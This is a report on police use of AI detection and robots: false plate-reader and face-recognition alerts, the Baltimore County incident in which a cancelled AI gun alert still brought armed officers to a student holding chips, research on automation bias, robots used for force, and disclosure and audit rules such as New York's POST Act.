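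An alert can also be wrong when the camera reads every character correctly. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers drew guns on Brittney Gilliam and four girls and made them lie face down in a parking lot. Her plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle's, but the motorcycle was from Montana and she was driving a family car. The city agreed to pay $1.9 million. Two years earlier, deputies in California had held Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint in a rental car. Police had already recovered the car after someone reported it stolen, but nobody had removed it from the list of stolen vehicles. An outdated entry can trigger an alert each time a camera reads the plate correctly, so better cameras would make this problem slightly worse.

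Officers could have caught most of these mistakes in seconds by reading the plate aloud and comparing the state, make and color of the car with the record. Catching an outdated entry takes a little longer, because a dispatcher has to ask the department that filed the report whether the car is still missing. Even a correct reading doesn't prove much about the driver. In 2025 a police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package, partly because plate readers had recorded her car in the town. She gathered video showing that she hadn't gone to the house, and the police dropped the charge.

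### When the camera can follow someone

A camera on a van scans people who come to it, and London's police put up signs to alert passers-by. A robot can enter a hallway, approach someone to get a better picture and follow them if they walk away. Getting closer should reduce errors, as it does in gun detection. But a robot that follows someone also has many more chances to make a false match, and a police record of where it met people could show which apartment a tenant visits at night.

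Patrol robots also scan the same people repeatedly. A robot that scanned 500 tenants every night against a list of 1,800 photos would make about 182,500 scans a year and, at the error rate from the Corsight test, produce around three false alerts. All three might well be for the same tenant, because someone who resembles a person on the list today will still resemble that person tomorrow. In the laboratory's test, seven false alerts came from three people for this reason. To avoid repeated false alerts, a robot would need a record of people officers have already cleared, which means storing the faces of people who have done nothing wrong.

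Few police forces are known to use robots to identify people by face or number plate. The best-documented American cases are the patrol robots in Huntington Park (faces and plates) and Salem (plates). Thailand's police announced in April 2025 that a robot with face recognition would watch a festival crowd in Nakhon Pathom and alert officers to wanted people. This was a publicity launch, so it is poor evidence of how well the robot worked.

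Some departments have ruled out face recognition on their robot dogs. Los Angeles police, for example, promised the city that theirs would not have it. However, a detective could later run a photo search on a still from the robot's stored video. Banning face recognition in the robot prevents live alerts, but a ban protects the people the robot films only if it also covers searches of the recordings.

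The Metropolitan Police are starting a six-month trial in which a small number of officers can use face recognition to check the identity of a person in front of them. These officers can at least ask for a name and look at a passport, but a robot's operator may be in another building, and the person on camera may not realize that anyone is trying to identify them.

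## From alert to armed encounter: how the human check works and fails

Vendors and police usually respond to concerns about false alarms by pointing to the human check. On October 20, 2025, trained staff reviewed a gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly saw no gun and canceled the alert within about two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

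### What happened at Kenwood

That evening 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home from football practice. They were eating Doritos their coach had given them. The times below come from a joint statement by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the county police and a county councilman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The gun detection company Omnilert sends an alert for review |
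| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department school-safety facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

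The students' lawsuit puts the arrival at 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026). The officers' body cameras could probably show which arrival time is correct.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded in a November 2025 report that the bag itself hadn't triggered the alert. The report found that Allen was holding an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers" near his hip or pocket, according to the Baltimore Banner. The position and angle of his hand looked threatening. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image. Both explanations could be true, since a shiny edge sticking out of a hand near a pocket may well look like a pistol on a security camera.

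Omnilert's reviewers saw the image before anyone in the county and forwarded it. Fifteen people then received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal, Catherine Smith, opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text saying the alert had been canceled. Smith told them she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken with police, who said they had already cleared the grounds.

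According to the complaint, as described in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars and eight officers came, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. Body-camera footage released by police shows officers handcuffing and searching Allen, WMAR-2 News reported. The officers found no weapon. One allegedly told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

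Nobody fired a shot, but the encounter harmed Allen. A month later, he was in therapy and avoiding the benches where police had found him, according to his grandfather.

### Who could cancel, and who could still call

In Baltimore County, a few trained safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert and notify police, or cancel it, which should end the matter. Principals and other employees receive the same alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes." The district expects them to work with the central office if something happens.

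A principal who believes there is a gunman outside her school can't simply set that belief aside. The rule took away her authority over the alert, but she could still start a police response with one message to an officer she knew. The arrangement could have worked if she had reliably known that someone else had already made the decision.

Training might have taught her to check. Officials told investigators that administrators and principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but they had no attendance logs to confirm it. The inspector general found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alerts and had given no individual training.

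The report recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said that it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

The inspector general also found that the software had shown no bias, because it tracks a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. This addresses only part of the concern raised by Allen's family. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if a dark object stands out less against darker skin in a dim image. Checking for this would require comparing false alerts per student across groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about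 white students, which an audit of the software can't determine.

### The lawsuit and the replies

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials, alleging an unlawful stop and search, false imprisonment and negligence. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) gives the account of the group representing them, the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. No court has ruled on the claims.

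The complaint alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. It also alleges that the principal did not check whether the alert was still active before she sent the resource officer a screenshot, more than ten minutes after the cancellation. This may conflict with the inspector general's report, in which the principal says she tried to contact safety staff. How much blame she bears could depend on when she tried. If she failed to reach them before contacting the officer, she had reason to wait or call someone else, but a call made afterwards would not have served as a check.

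The students' complaint alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). This seems too strong, since the county had a protocol and three people followed it correctly. A fairer criticism is that nothing stopped a canceled alert from starting again through a different channel. Besides damages, the students seek a court order that would address this by barring the county from using the detector until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

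In the days after the incident, the schools superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do," and Omnilert said the alert was a false positive but the system had responded as designed, Government Technology reported. A year later Omnilert was more apologetic. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) quotes the company as saying that what the students went through "should not have happened." The company still defended its process, saying that staff had canceled the alert quickly and "everyone who received it was notified."

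Omnilert is right that human review produced the correct answer, but a person can be notified by phone without seeing the message. The inspector general found that the way the alert appeared on a phone could hide the cancellation, so the failure was partly due to product design. The school system and police declined to comment on the lawsuit, though both had earlier acknowledged a need for improvement.

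### How the doubt disappears

A detector's output is a guess with a confidence score, but at Kenwood the alert soon lost its score as people passed it on. Omnilert's staff sent an image for someone else to judge, the principal took a screenshot of it, and the resource officer passed the screenshot to the precinct. Officers then answered a call about a suspicious person with a weapon.

Each of these people could think they were only passing on a concern. But a screenshot doesn't change when the alert is later cancelled, and the final description gives no hint that a camera had raised the suspicion, that no witness had seen a gun, or that three officials had already rejected the alert.

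The officers learned at some point where the report had come from. One allegedly said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches, and another muttered about "stupid AI cameras." The published accounts don't establish whether they knew this before they drew their guns, when the information would have been most useful.

Sending an alert to more people raises the risk that someone will miss its cancellation and call the police. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 5 percent chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. If each has only a 1 percent chance, it is still about 14 percent. Most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, because they assume someone else is handling it. But in a district that sends thousands of alerts, there are many chances for someone to call by mistake.

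At Kenwood, a police facilitator had helped cancel the alert, yet the precinct treated a report about it as new. To learn of the cancellation, somebody at the precinct would have had to know that an alert existed and look up its status.

The information officers receive before they arrive can change what they do at the scene. Paul Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put 306 working officers through a firearms simulator in which a man suddenly pulled a phone from his clothing. When the dispatcher gave no update about an object, 28 percent of officers shot him, compared with 62 percent when officers heard that he appeared to have a gun and 6 percent when they heard that he seemed to be on a phone.

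A simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real encounter, and officers may shoot more readily at a screen. The comparison between the groups is still informative because each officer heard a randomly assigned message. In Chicago, too, the officer who fired toward a boy after hearing fireworks was responding to a gunshot alert.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Much of the relevant research uses pairs of face photos, where the experimenter knows for certain whether both show the same person.

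John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces looked. Some volunteers also saw an earlier verdict on whether each pair showed the same person. They could tell the pairs apart equally well either way, but a verdict shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. It had the same effect whether it was attributed to a human or a computer. This fits Kenwood fairly well, where a principal passed the alert to the resource officer and a police officer passed it to the precinct. An alert may keep its influence even when it no longer appears to come from a machine.

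People also overlook errors they would have spotted alone. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock ran five experiments in which participants saw decisions from a system that was more than 90 percent accurate. Seeing these decisions improved participants' judgments, but they still did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that unaided people judged correctly more than 89 percent of the time, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

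A confidence score can bias people just as a verdict can. In a 2025 experiment, 149 people played the part of face examiners and compared a culprit's photo with three candidates that software had supposedly found. The experimenters assigned the software's confidence scores to the candidates at random. Participants tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the culprit.

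Wrong automated suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast scans after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

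The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) provides a smaller but more realistic sample of 42 alerts from the force's early trials. Officers rejected 16 alerts and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 turned out to be the wrong person. Officers' checks removed more than a third of the alerts, but nearly two-thirds of the stops were still mistakes. London's software is far better now, so fewer errors reach officers, but that doesn't show that officers have become better at catching them.

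Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real threat. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. School gun alerts are closer to the second case, because so few need police. In Baltimore County, canceling every alert would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

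This makes the Kenwood cancellation weaker evidence for human review than Omnilert suggests. The reviewers were right, but it's unclear from this case whether they would have recognized a real pistol. None of these experiments tested school staff on gun images. A district could test them by occasionally adding staged pictures of real guns to the review queue, counting how many the reviewers confirm, and clearly marking the pictures as tests afterwards. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep their screeners alert.

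### What review costs when the gun is real

Omnilert's review and the county's both take time, and in a shooting that delay could lead to more deaths. At Kenwood, the second review took two minutes and police arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which gives a rough idea of the delays involved.

Suppose a district receives 2,000 alerts, 20 of which require police. Suppose also that one cancellation in 100 gets lost, and that one lost cancellation in ten leads somebody to call the police by mistake. The last two figures are invented, but we can use them to compare three procedures.

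| Procedure | Police arrive after a real alert | Needless armed arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Send police on every alert | 6 minutes | 1,980 |
| Send police only after staff confirm | 8 minutes | about 2 |
| Send police at once and turn them back if staff cancel | 6 minutes | about 20 |

Review before dispatch delays the response to 20 serious incidents by two minutes each and prevents almost 2,000 armed arrivals. That seems worthwhile unless the delay comes during a shooting. The third procedure avoids the delay, but officers are already on their way, so they arrive armed whenever a cancellation fails to reach them. It would suit a district where cancellations reliably reach patrol cars, which they did not in Baltimore County.

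Staff could save time without sending armed officers to a child by warning teachers or moving students away as soon as a credible alert arrives, while someone else reviews the image. After a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, a committee of the state legislature found that the school's alert system hadn't warned enough of the staff. It concluded that more could probably have been done "if the alert had reached more teachers sooner," Good Morning America reported. A mistaken warning would frighten people and interrupt lessons, but it wouldn't lead to anyone being held at gunpoint.

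The AI Incident Database describes a similar case in November 2025 at another Baltimore County school, Parkville High. An AI system reported a possible gun, students were relocated and police found no threat. The authorities sent police, so the case isn't a clear example of warning first and dispatching later.

### Which fixes have evidence

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. The group represents the plaintiffs, but its proposals address the points where the Kenwood response went wrong, and most would also apply to gunshot or face alerts.

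The case most directly supports making sure that a cancellation reaches everyone who sees the alert, though no controlled test has evaluated this fix. The inspector general's advice to replace texts with the app should help, because the app can show the picture and its current status on one screen. A screenshot would still not update, so the image itself could carry a case number and an expiry time. A dispatcher could then look up the number before sending anyone, which would probably take seconds.

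A district could test the repair by sending drill alerts, canceling them and asking recipients whether they think the alert is still active. Ten drills with 15 recipients would give 150 chances to miss a cancellation. If nobody missed one, the district could be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate was below about 2 percent. That may still be too high with so many recipients, which is a reason to follow the inspector general's other suggestion and shorten the list.

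The evidence on how dispatchers should word these alerts is indirect. Taylor's experiment shows that officers act on what a dispatcher tells them, and that an accurate description can prevent mistaken shootings. It didn't test a hedged message such as "camera software flagged a possible gun, no witness, not confirmed," and officers might hear only the word "gun." A police academy that already owns a simulator could test fairly cheaply whether officers take in the hedge, by running the same scenario with several scripts. Until then, the best-supported wording is a plain account of what a person has seen.

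Institutions promise training more readily than any other remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Alice Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested 152 people before and after courses in comparing faces. One-hour and half-day courses had no effect on accuracy, although 93 percent of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced a modest gain. David White and colleagues (2015), in *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*, found that passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

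School staff need to know procedure as well as how to judge images. A short session could reasonably teach a principal whom to call and where the cancellation appears, since these are facts rather than perceptual skills. Baltimore County should therefore expect more from its retraining on procedure than from any lesson on distinguishing a gun from a snack in an image.

Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer to do the task. For gun alerts, the reviewer could first see the image without the AI's box or score and type what the person is holding. This may well reduce automation bias, but it could also lead a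 reviewer to miss a small pistol that the box would have marked. Showing the box a few seconds later and asking again would be a sensible compromise to test.

Independent corroboration has the clearest rationale. If two people each wrongly confirm 10 percent of harmless images, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 1 percent of them. If both look at the same misleading still, they will tend to make the same mistake, so the second opinion may add almost nothing. In the Kenwood case, the principal, the resource officer and the precinct all became part of the chain, but none of them added new evidence.

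New evidence might have been easy to get. The school's cameras could presumably have shown the benches live at 7:17 without putting anyone in danger. A coach might still have been nearby too, but asking one to walk over is a bad idea if the gun could be real. Detroit's settlement over wrongful face-recognition arrests follows the same principle by requiring police to have evidence beyond the software's match before they arrest someone.

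Police will sometimes be unable to confirm an alert, as when a camera picks up what looks like a rifle for two seconds before the person walks out of view. They may then have to act on the alert alone. They can still watch from a distance first, approach more carefully and say over the radio that nobody has confirmed a weapon.

Maryland could collect data on some of these proposals. A 2025 state law requires the Maryland Center for School Safety to study how middle and high schools can best detect deadly weapons and report them rapidly to police, according to the center's interim report, *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*. The researchers could use Baltimore County's alert records to measure how long each review took and how often somebody acted on an alert after staff had canceled it.

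## Robots that use force

Police can use force through a robot while its operator stays out of reach, whereas the danger after a false alert comes from an armed officer who has to decide at the scene whether to shoot. American police have killed someone with a robot once, in Dallas in 2016. Cities, lawmakers and manufacturers have since argued about whether police should be allowed to do so again.

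### Dallas, 2016

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, killed five police officers during a rally in downtown Dallas. Police fought a 45-minute gun battle with him and tried to negotiate, but the talks broke down. They then killed him with a pound of the explosive C-4, which a bomb-disposal robot placed behind a wall next to him, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

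The robot was a remote-controlled Remotec Andros from a program that passes military equipment to police. The police chief, David Brown, said his officers had improvised the plan in "about 15, 20 minutes." Nothing in the 12 pages of training material that the department later released suggests that the department had ever considered arming the robot, according to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*.

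In January 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers who killed Johnson. The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). Johnson might have killed more people, so the decision to kill him may well have been justified, but without the transcripts outsiders can't judge whether police could safely have waited.

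SWAT officers said they had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone, iNFOnews reported. The deception may do lasting harm, because negotiators in places such as Pullman, Washington, now want to send phones to barricaded people by robot, and someone who remembers Dallas has good reason not to let the robot come near.

### San Francisco and Oakland

In 2022, San Francisco's police sought approval for a policy on robots and other equipment, as a California law on military-style equipment requires. The policy allowed police to use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The Board of Supervisors approved it eight to three on November 29. In the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Police Chief William Scott called such force "a last resort option".

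A week later, after a public backlash, the supervisors voted unanimously to ban the practice for now and sent the question back to a committee, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). Oakland's police had also sought permission to use robots for force but dropped the request that October.

EFF opposed the San Francisco policy partly because police tend to use emergency equipment increasingly in ordinary situations. Its examples, such as military drones flying over protests, involve surveillance. Lethal force by robot hasn't spread in the same way. The Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, writes that American police haven't used it since Dallas. That may be because departments don't want it, or because public opposition has deterred them from asking for it.

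### The case for force at a distance

The strongest argument for armed robots is that they could protect suspects as well as officers. Isaacs and colleagues argue that officers who have to decide in person whether to use force are frightened and under stress, which impairs their judgment. An operator who can't be hurt can hold fire when it isn't clear what a suspect is doing, and the extra time may allow a negotiator to end the standoff.

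If force is still necessary, a robot could let officers use a less deadly weapon. A Taser works only at fairly short range, so officers often can't use one against someone with a gun. A robot could carry the Taser close enough while the officers stay behind cover. Some people who oppose lethal robots therefore accept ones with less-lethal weapons.

### The case against

Critics worry that distance makes it easier to use force. An operator who sees someone on a screen may feel less moral resistance to hurting them than if they were in the same room. Several people can watch the video and share in the decision, so each may feel less responsible. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that a group might also be calmer than a lone officer. Los Angeles requires two senior officers to approve each use of its robot dog. If the same rule applied to an armed robot, the second opinion could improve the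 decision, or sharing it could make each officer feel less responsible.

There are practical dangers too. A weapon could misfire and injure a bystander, or someone could hack the robot.

The legal objection is harder to answer. The US Constitution requires police force to be reasonable. Department rules and training assume that the officer deciding whether to use force is at the scene and may fear for his safety, but a remote operator has no such fear. Isaacs and colleagues argue that a suspect who fires at officers may give them grounds to shoot, but firing at a robot "hardly justifies the use of force". In 2024, a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, fired at a police robot dog, though he also exchanged gunfire with officers.

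This objection doesn't rule out all remote force, because police may also act to protect other people, such as hostages, neighbors or officers outside, who may be in range even if the operator isn't. But police would need to show that the suspect threatened one of these people, and an operator's fear for their own safety would count for little.

### What evidence there is

The evidence on emotional detachment among military drone operators is thin. Isaacs and colleagues relay one pilot's remark that the job was "like a video game," which shows that detachment can happen but not how often. Military operators are also a poor guide to police work because they may be far from a target they regard as an enemy, while a police operator may be parked outside the building listening to a negotiator talk with the suspect. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that the question needs more study.

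Paul Taylor's simulator experiment offers some indirect evidence that being safe doesn't guarantee patience. The officers were in no physical danger, yet 28 percent shot a man holding a phone even when the dispatcher hadn't given them a misleading update. But the exercise asked them to act as if they were in danger, whereas a robot's operator would know he was safe.

In the Los Angeles standoff of June 2025, by contrast, SWAT officers behind a shield didn't return a gunman's fire. Protection may have helped them wait, as supporters of armed robots would predict, although a shield was enough to protect them. They still used chemical agents, so protection didn't remove the need for force.

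Supporters and critics of armed robots are partly talking about different outcomes. In the ten-year review of Los Angeles SWAT, officers used force in 105 of 1,350 incidents. If having a robot with a Taser led them to use force in 10 percent of the others, they would use force about 125 more times, more than doubling the total. But in some of the original 105 incidents, officers might have used the Taser instead of a gun. Armed robots could therefore save lives and still increase the use of force, so a study would have to count deaths, injuries and uses of force separately.

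A police academy could test part of this without arming a real robot. It could randomly assign officers to face the same simulated suspect either in person or through a robot's camera, and let them wait, use a Taser or shoot. With 306 officers, as in Taylor's experiment, the test would have a better than 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mistaken shootings from 28 to 14 percent. The test couldn't reproduce real fear, so it would probably understate any calming effect of distance.

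### What the makers promise

In 2022, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers, including Agility Robotics, ANYbotics and the Chinese company Unitree, signed an open letter pledging not to weaponize their robots, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Los Angeles separately bars any weapon on its robot dog, as does the manufacturer's contract.

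The pledge binds only the companies that signed it. According to the ACLU of Florida, Ghost Robotics has built a rifle-carrying robot dog and markets it to the military. A pledge also does little about machines that police already own, unless the maker can switch them off remotely. Boston Dynamics says it can do this with Spot. The Dallas robot, however, was built for bomb disposal and became a weapon only when officers attached the explosive.

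Companies can also change their minds about weapons. Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which supplies many American police drones, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He called such bans "ultimately misguided," EFF reported. He was talking about the military, but the same reasoning could apply to police.

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-armed drone in 2022 as an answer to mass shootings and paused the project after a backlash. An Axon executive was again discussing the idea in 2026, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026).

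### Bills and bans

Federal aviation rules forbid armed drones, and Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states that had also addressed them. No equivalent national rule covers ground robots, so robot dogs are less regulated than drones. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF in late November, Guariglia (2026) claimed that no laws protect Americans from police use of armed drones or robots. That is nearly true of ground robots but overstated for drones, given the federal ban.

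The most advanced state proposal is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, which the House passed by 155 votes to one in May 2026. Making, selling or operating a robot with a weapon would become a crime punishable by at least 18 months in custody. The bill was still in a Senate committee in July, shortly before the formal session ended, and Guariglia's article suggests that it hadn't become law by late November. Boston Dynamics testified for the proposal. A ban would suit the company's principles and also its business, since its competitors would have to follow the same rule and the public might become less wary of robots.

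California came closer in 2024, when both chambers unanimously passed a ban with no exception for police, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it would limit beneficial police uses. A second attempt failed in February 2026. In New York, one proposal would exempt police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Another would apply specifically to police and also forbid unarmed robots that might injure someone, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). That bill was in committee in January 2026.

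Atlanta's council acted in October 2026 (Ritchie, 2026, *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott*). Liliana Bakhtiari had proposed the measure after the Pentagon announced a command for autonomous warfare. As introduced, it would stop police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight (Abusaid, 2026, *'Robots with guns'*). That wording wouldn't cover what happened in Dallas, where officers controlled the robot throughout and didn't need to acquire an armed one.

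### Gas, noise and blocked doors

Robots can also hurt or coerce people without a gun or a bomb. Police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. Axon has bought a company whose drone can set off five bangs in a row at 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun. If both figures were measured at the same distance, each bang would have about 18 times the sound pressure of a handgun shot. The seller calls this a "sound distraction system," and a law that defines a weapon as something designed to injure might not cover it.

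A robot can use force with its own body, without carrying anything most people would call a weapon. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools in fall 2026. The drones can spray irritants and crash into a gunman, so they could still ram people if the irritant were removed. EFF objects that demonstrations have used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who fires at a drone could hit students running away behind it. A heavy ground robot could also pin a suspect against a wall or block a doorway.

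The table applies three rules to four cases. The Policing Project's rule is a model that it offers to lawmakers.

| Rule | Bomb used to kill, as in Dallas | Pepper spray | Pinning a suspect | Blocking an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's 2022 ban | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless deadly | Allowed |
| Massachusetts bill | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Policing Project's model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Mostly forbidden |

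San Francisco's rule covers only deadly force. The Massachusetts bill is broader because it counts irritants as weapons and separately forbids anyone, including police, to "physically restrain" a person with a robot. It is unclear whether a robot standing in a doorway would count as restraining the person inside.

The bill also lets police use an armed robot to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. This would help them blow open a door to reach hostages. But the Dallas charge went off behind a wall, and a department could describe a similar explosion as an attempt to breach the wall. Lawmakers could prevent this by forbidding such a charge when officers know that someone is close enough to be killed.

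The Policing Project avoids most of these problems by focusing on what the robot does to people. Its model forbids physical threats and any use "reasonably likely to cause death or injury," whatever the robot carries. It proposes a moratorium on the use of force by robots, possibly until a task force has studied the weapons, the public's views and the legal changes needed. A separate provision forbids police to use a robot to touch people intentionally without their consent, or to obstruct their movement. It makes exceptions for protecting people during search and rescue and for keeping them away from a hazard.

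Those exceptions matter because some physical uses of a robot protect the suspect. On the Hollywood bus, Los Angeles police said they had put their robot dog between the sleeping man and his BB gun. A strict ban on blocking people might have forbidden this, though the exception for hazards would probably allow it. A robot standing in the bus's only open door would be harder to classify, because it might keep an armed man away from bystanders or trap a frightened man who was trying to surrender.

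## Disclosure and approval rules, and what audits found

Los Angeles police may not arm their robot dog, and New York's police have set themselves a similar rule. Residents can hold police to such rules only if the rules are public and someone outside the department can find out what the robots did. New York City requires its police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool. California requires elected officials to vote on military-type equipment, and Los Angeles asked for regular reports on its robot dog.

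### Who must disclose what

New York's 2020 Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires police to post a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance tool. The policy must explain what the tool can do, who may use it, how police store and share its data, and any known safety risks. Residents have 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must consider the comments and post a final version within another 45 days.

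The city council doesn't vote on the policy, and the commissioner doesn't have to change it in response to objections. The law doesn't limit which tools the police may use, as City & State's *Inspector general* noted. It also gives the police much discretion over what counts as a new tool. If they treat a purchase as an enhancement of an older tool, they only have to add a note to the existing policy, with no comment period. If they decide that the existing policy already covers it, they publish nothing.

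California's AB 481, passed in 2021, covers a list of military-type equipment that includes drones and remote-controlled ground vehicles. Before police seek money for this equipment or buy it, the city council or county board must approve a written policy at a public meeting, and police must post the draft at least 30 days before the hearing. Police must then publish a yearly report on how they used the equipment, what it cost, and any complaints or violations, and hold a public meeting afterwards. If the council or board finds that police broke the rules for a type of equipment, it must withdraw its approval or require changes.

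The state law also covers Los Angeles. The Police Commission, a civilian board, approved the use of a robot dog there in November 2022. In May 2023 the city council added its own condition, instructing the police to report every quarter on how they used the robot.

| | New York | California | Los Angeles robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What police disclose | Capabilities and rules for each tool | Rules, then yearly uses, costs, complaints and violations | Each deployment |
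| When the public can object | 45 days before the policy becomes final | At a hearing before approval and a meeting every year | At council and Police Commission meetings |
| Who can refuse the tool | The police and the mayor | The council or county board | The council |
| What follows a breach | The inspector general publishes the findings | The council must withdraw approval or require changes | No set penalty |

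None of these rules fines a department for a late or incomplete disclosure. California's law comes closest to a real penalty, because police can lose the right to use the equipment. But the council relies mainly on the department's own account of whether it broke the rules.

### A robot dog in a camera policy

New York's inspector general for the police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, audits the police department's policies every year. The May 2024 audit covered five tools that police had introduced in 2023, none of which had gone through a comment period.

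| Tool | What police published | What the auditors found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Digidog, the robot dog | Nothing new | Its arm, thermal camera, room mapping, gas sensor and safety risks |
| K5, the wheeled patrol robot | A note added to an existing policy | Safety risks |
| StarChase, which attaches GPS trackers to moving cars | A note | Its special rules, safety risks and who may receive the data |
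| IDEMIA, a phone app that compares fingerprints | A note | How long police keep the data and who can see it |
| A phone app that shows police records about the place the camera points at | A note | The same |

The inspector general accepted that four of the five extended older tools, so a note was the right form, though each note left out required information. The main dispute was over Digidog, which police had placed under their policy for "situational awareness cameras". NYPD (2023) lists five types of these, including pole cameras, throwable cameras and handheld scopes. Unlike a pole camera, Digidog can open a door and drag a 50-pound object.

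The police told the council in December 2023 that the law didn't require a separate policy for each type of hardware. The inspector general agreed that the law gave little guidance on how to treat similar tools, but concluded that tools could share a policy only if they had much the same capabilities and uses. The inspector general's reading is more convincing, because the police's would allow almost any device with a camera to be added to the camera policy without public comment.

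Grouping the tools also hid information that might have reassured people. The police unit that operated Digidog had a page-and-a-half internal guide that forbade arming the robot. The public policy didn't mention this ban, although weapons were among the things critics feared most. The guide also left out the public policy's rule that only the Chief of Department could authorize Digidog, so an officer who relied on the guide could have broken the policy without knowing it.

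The safety section was worse, reporting no known health or safety issues in wording that police used in the vast majority of their 36 policies. In the robot's manual, Boston Dynamics warns of broken bones, amputated fingers and death, and advises people to stay at least two meters away and not to use the robot in homes. Police acknowledged using it inside a residential building in July 2023. The advice about homes may be meant for everyday household use, and a police emergency could justify the risk. But residents could not weigh that risk, because the department had told them it knew of none.

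### Seven recommendations and a new law

The New York City Department of Investigation made seven recommendations. Police accepted five, at least in principle. They agreed to write a separate policy for Digidog, complete the notes on the other tools, disclose the K5's safety risks if they used it again, group only similar tools in future, and review existing groups.

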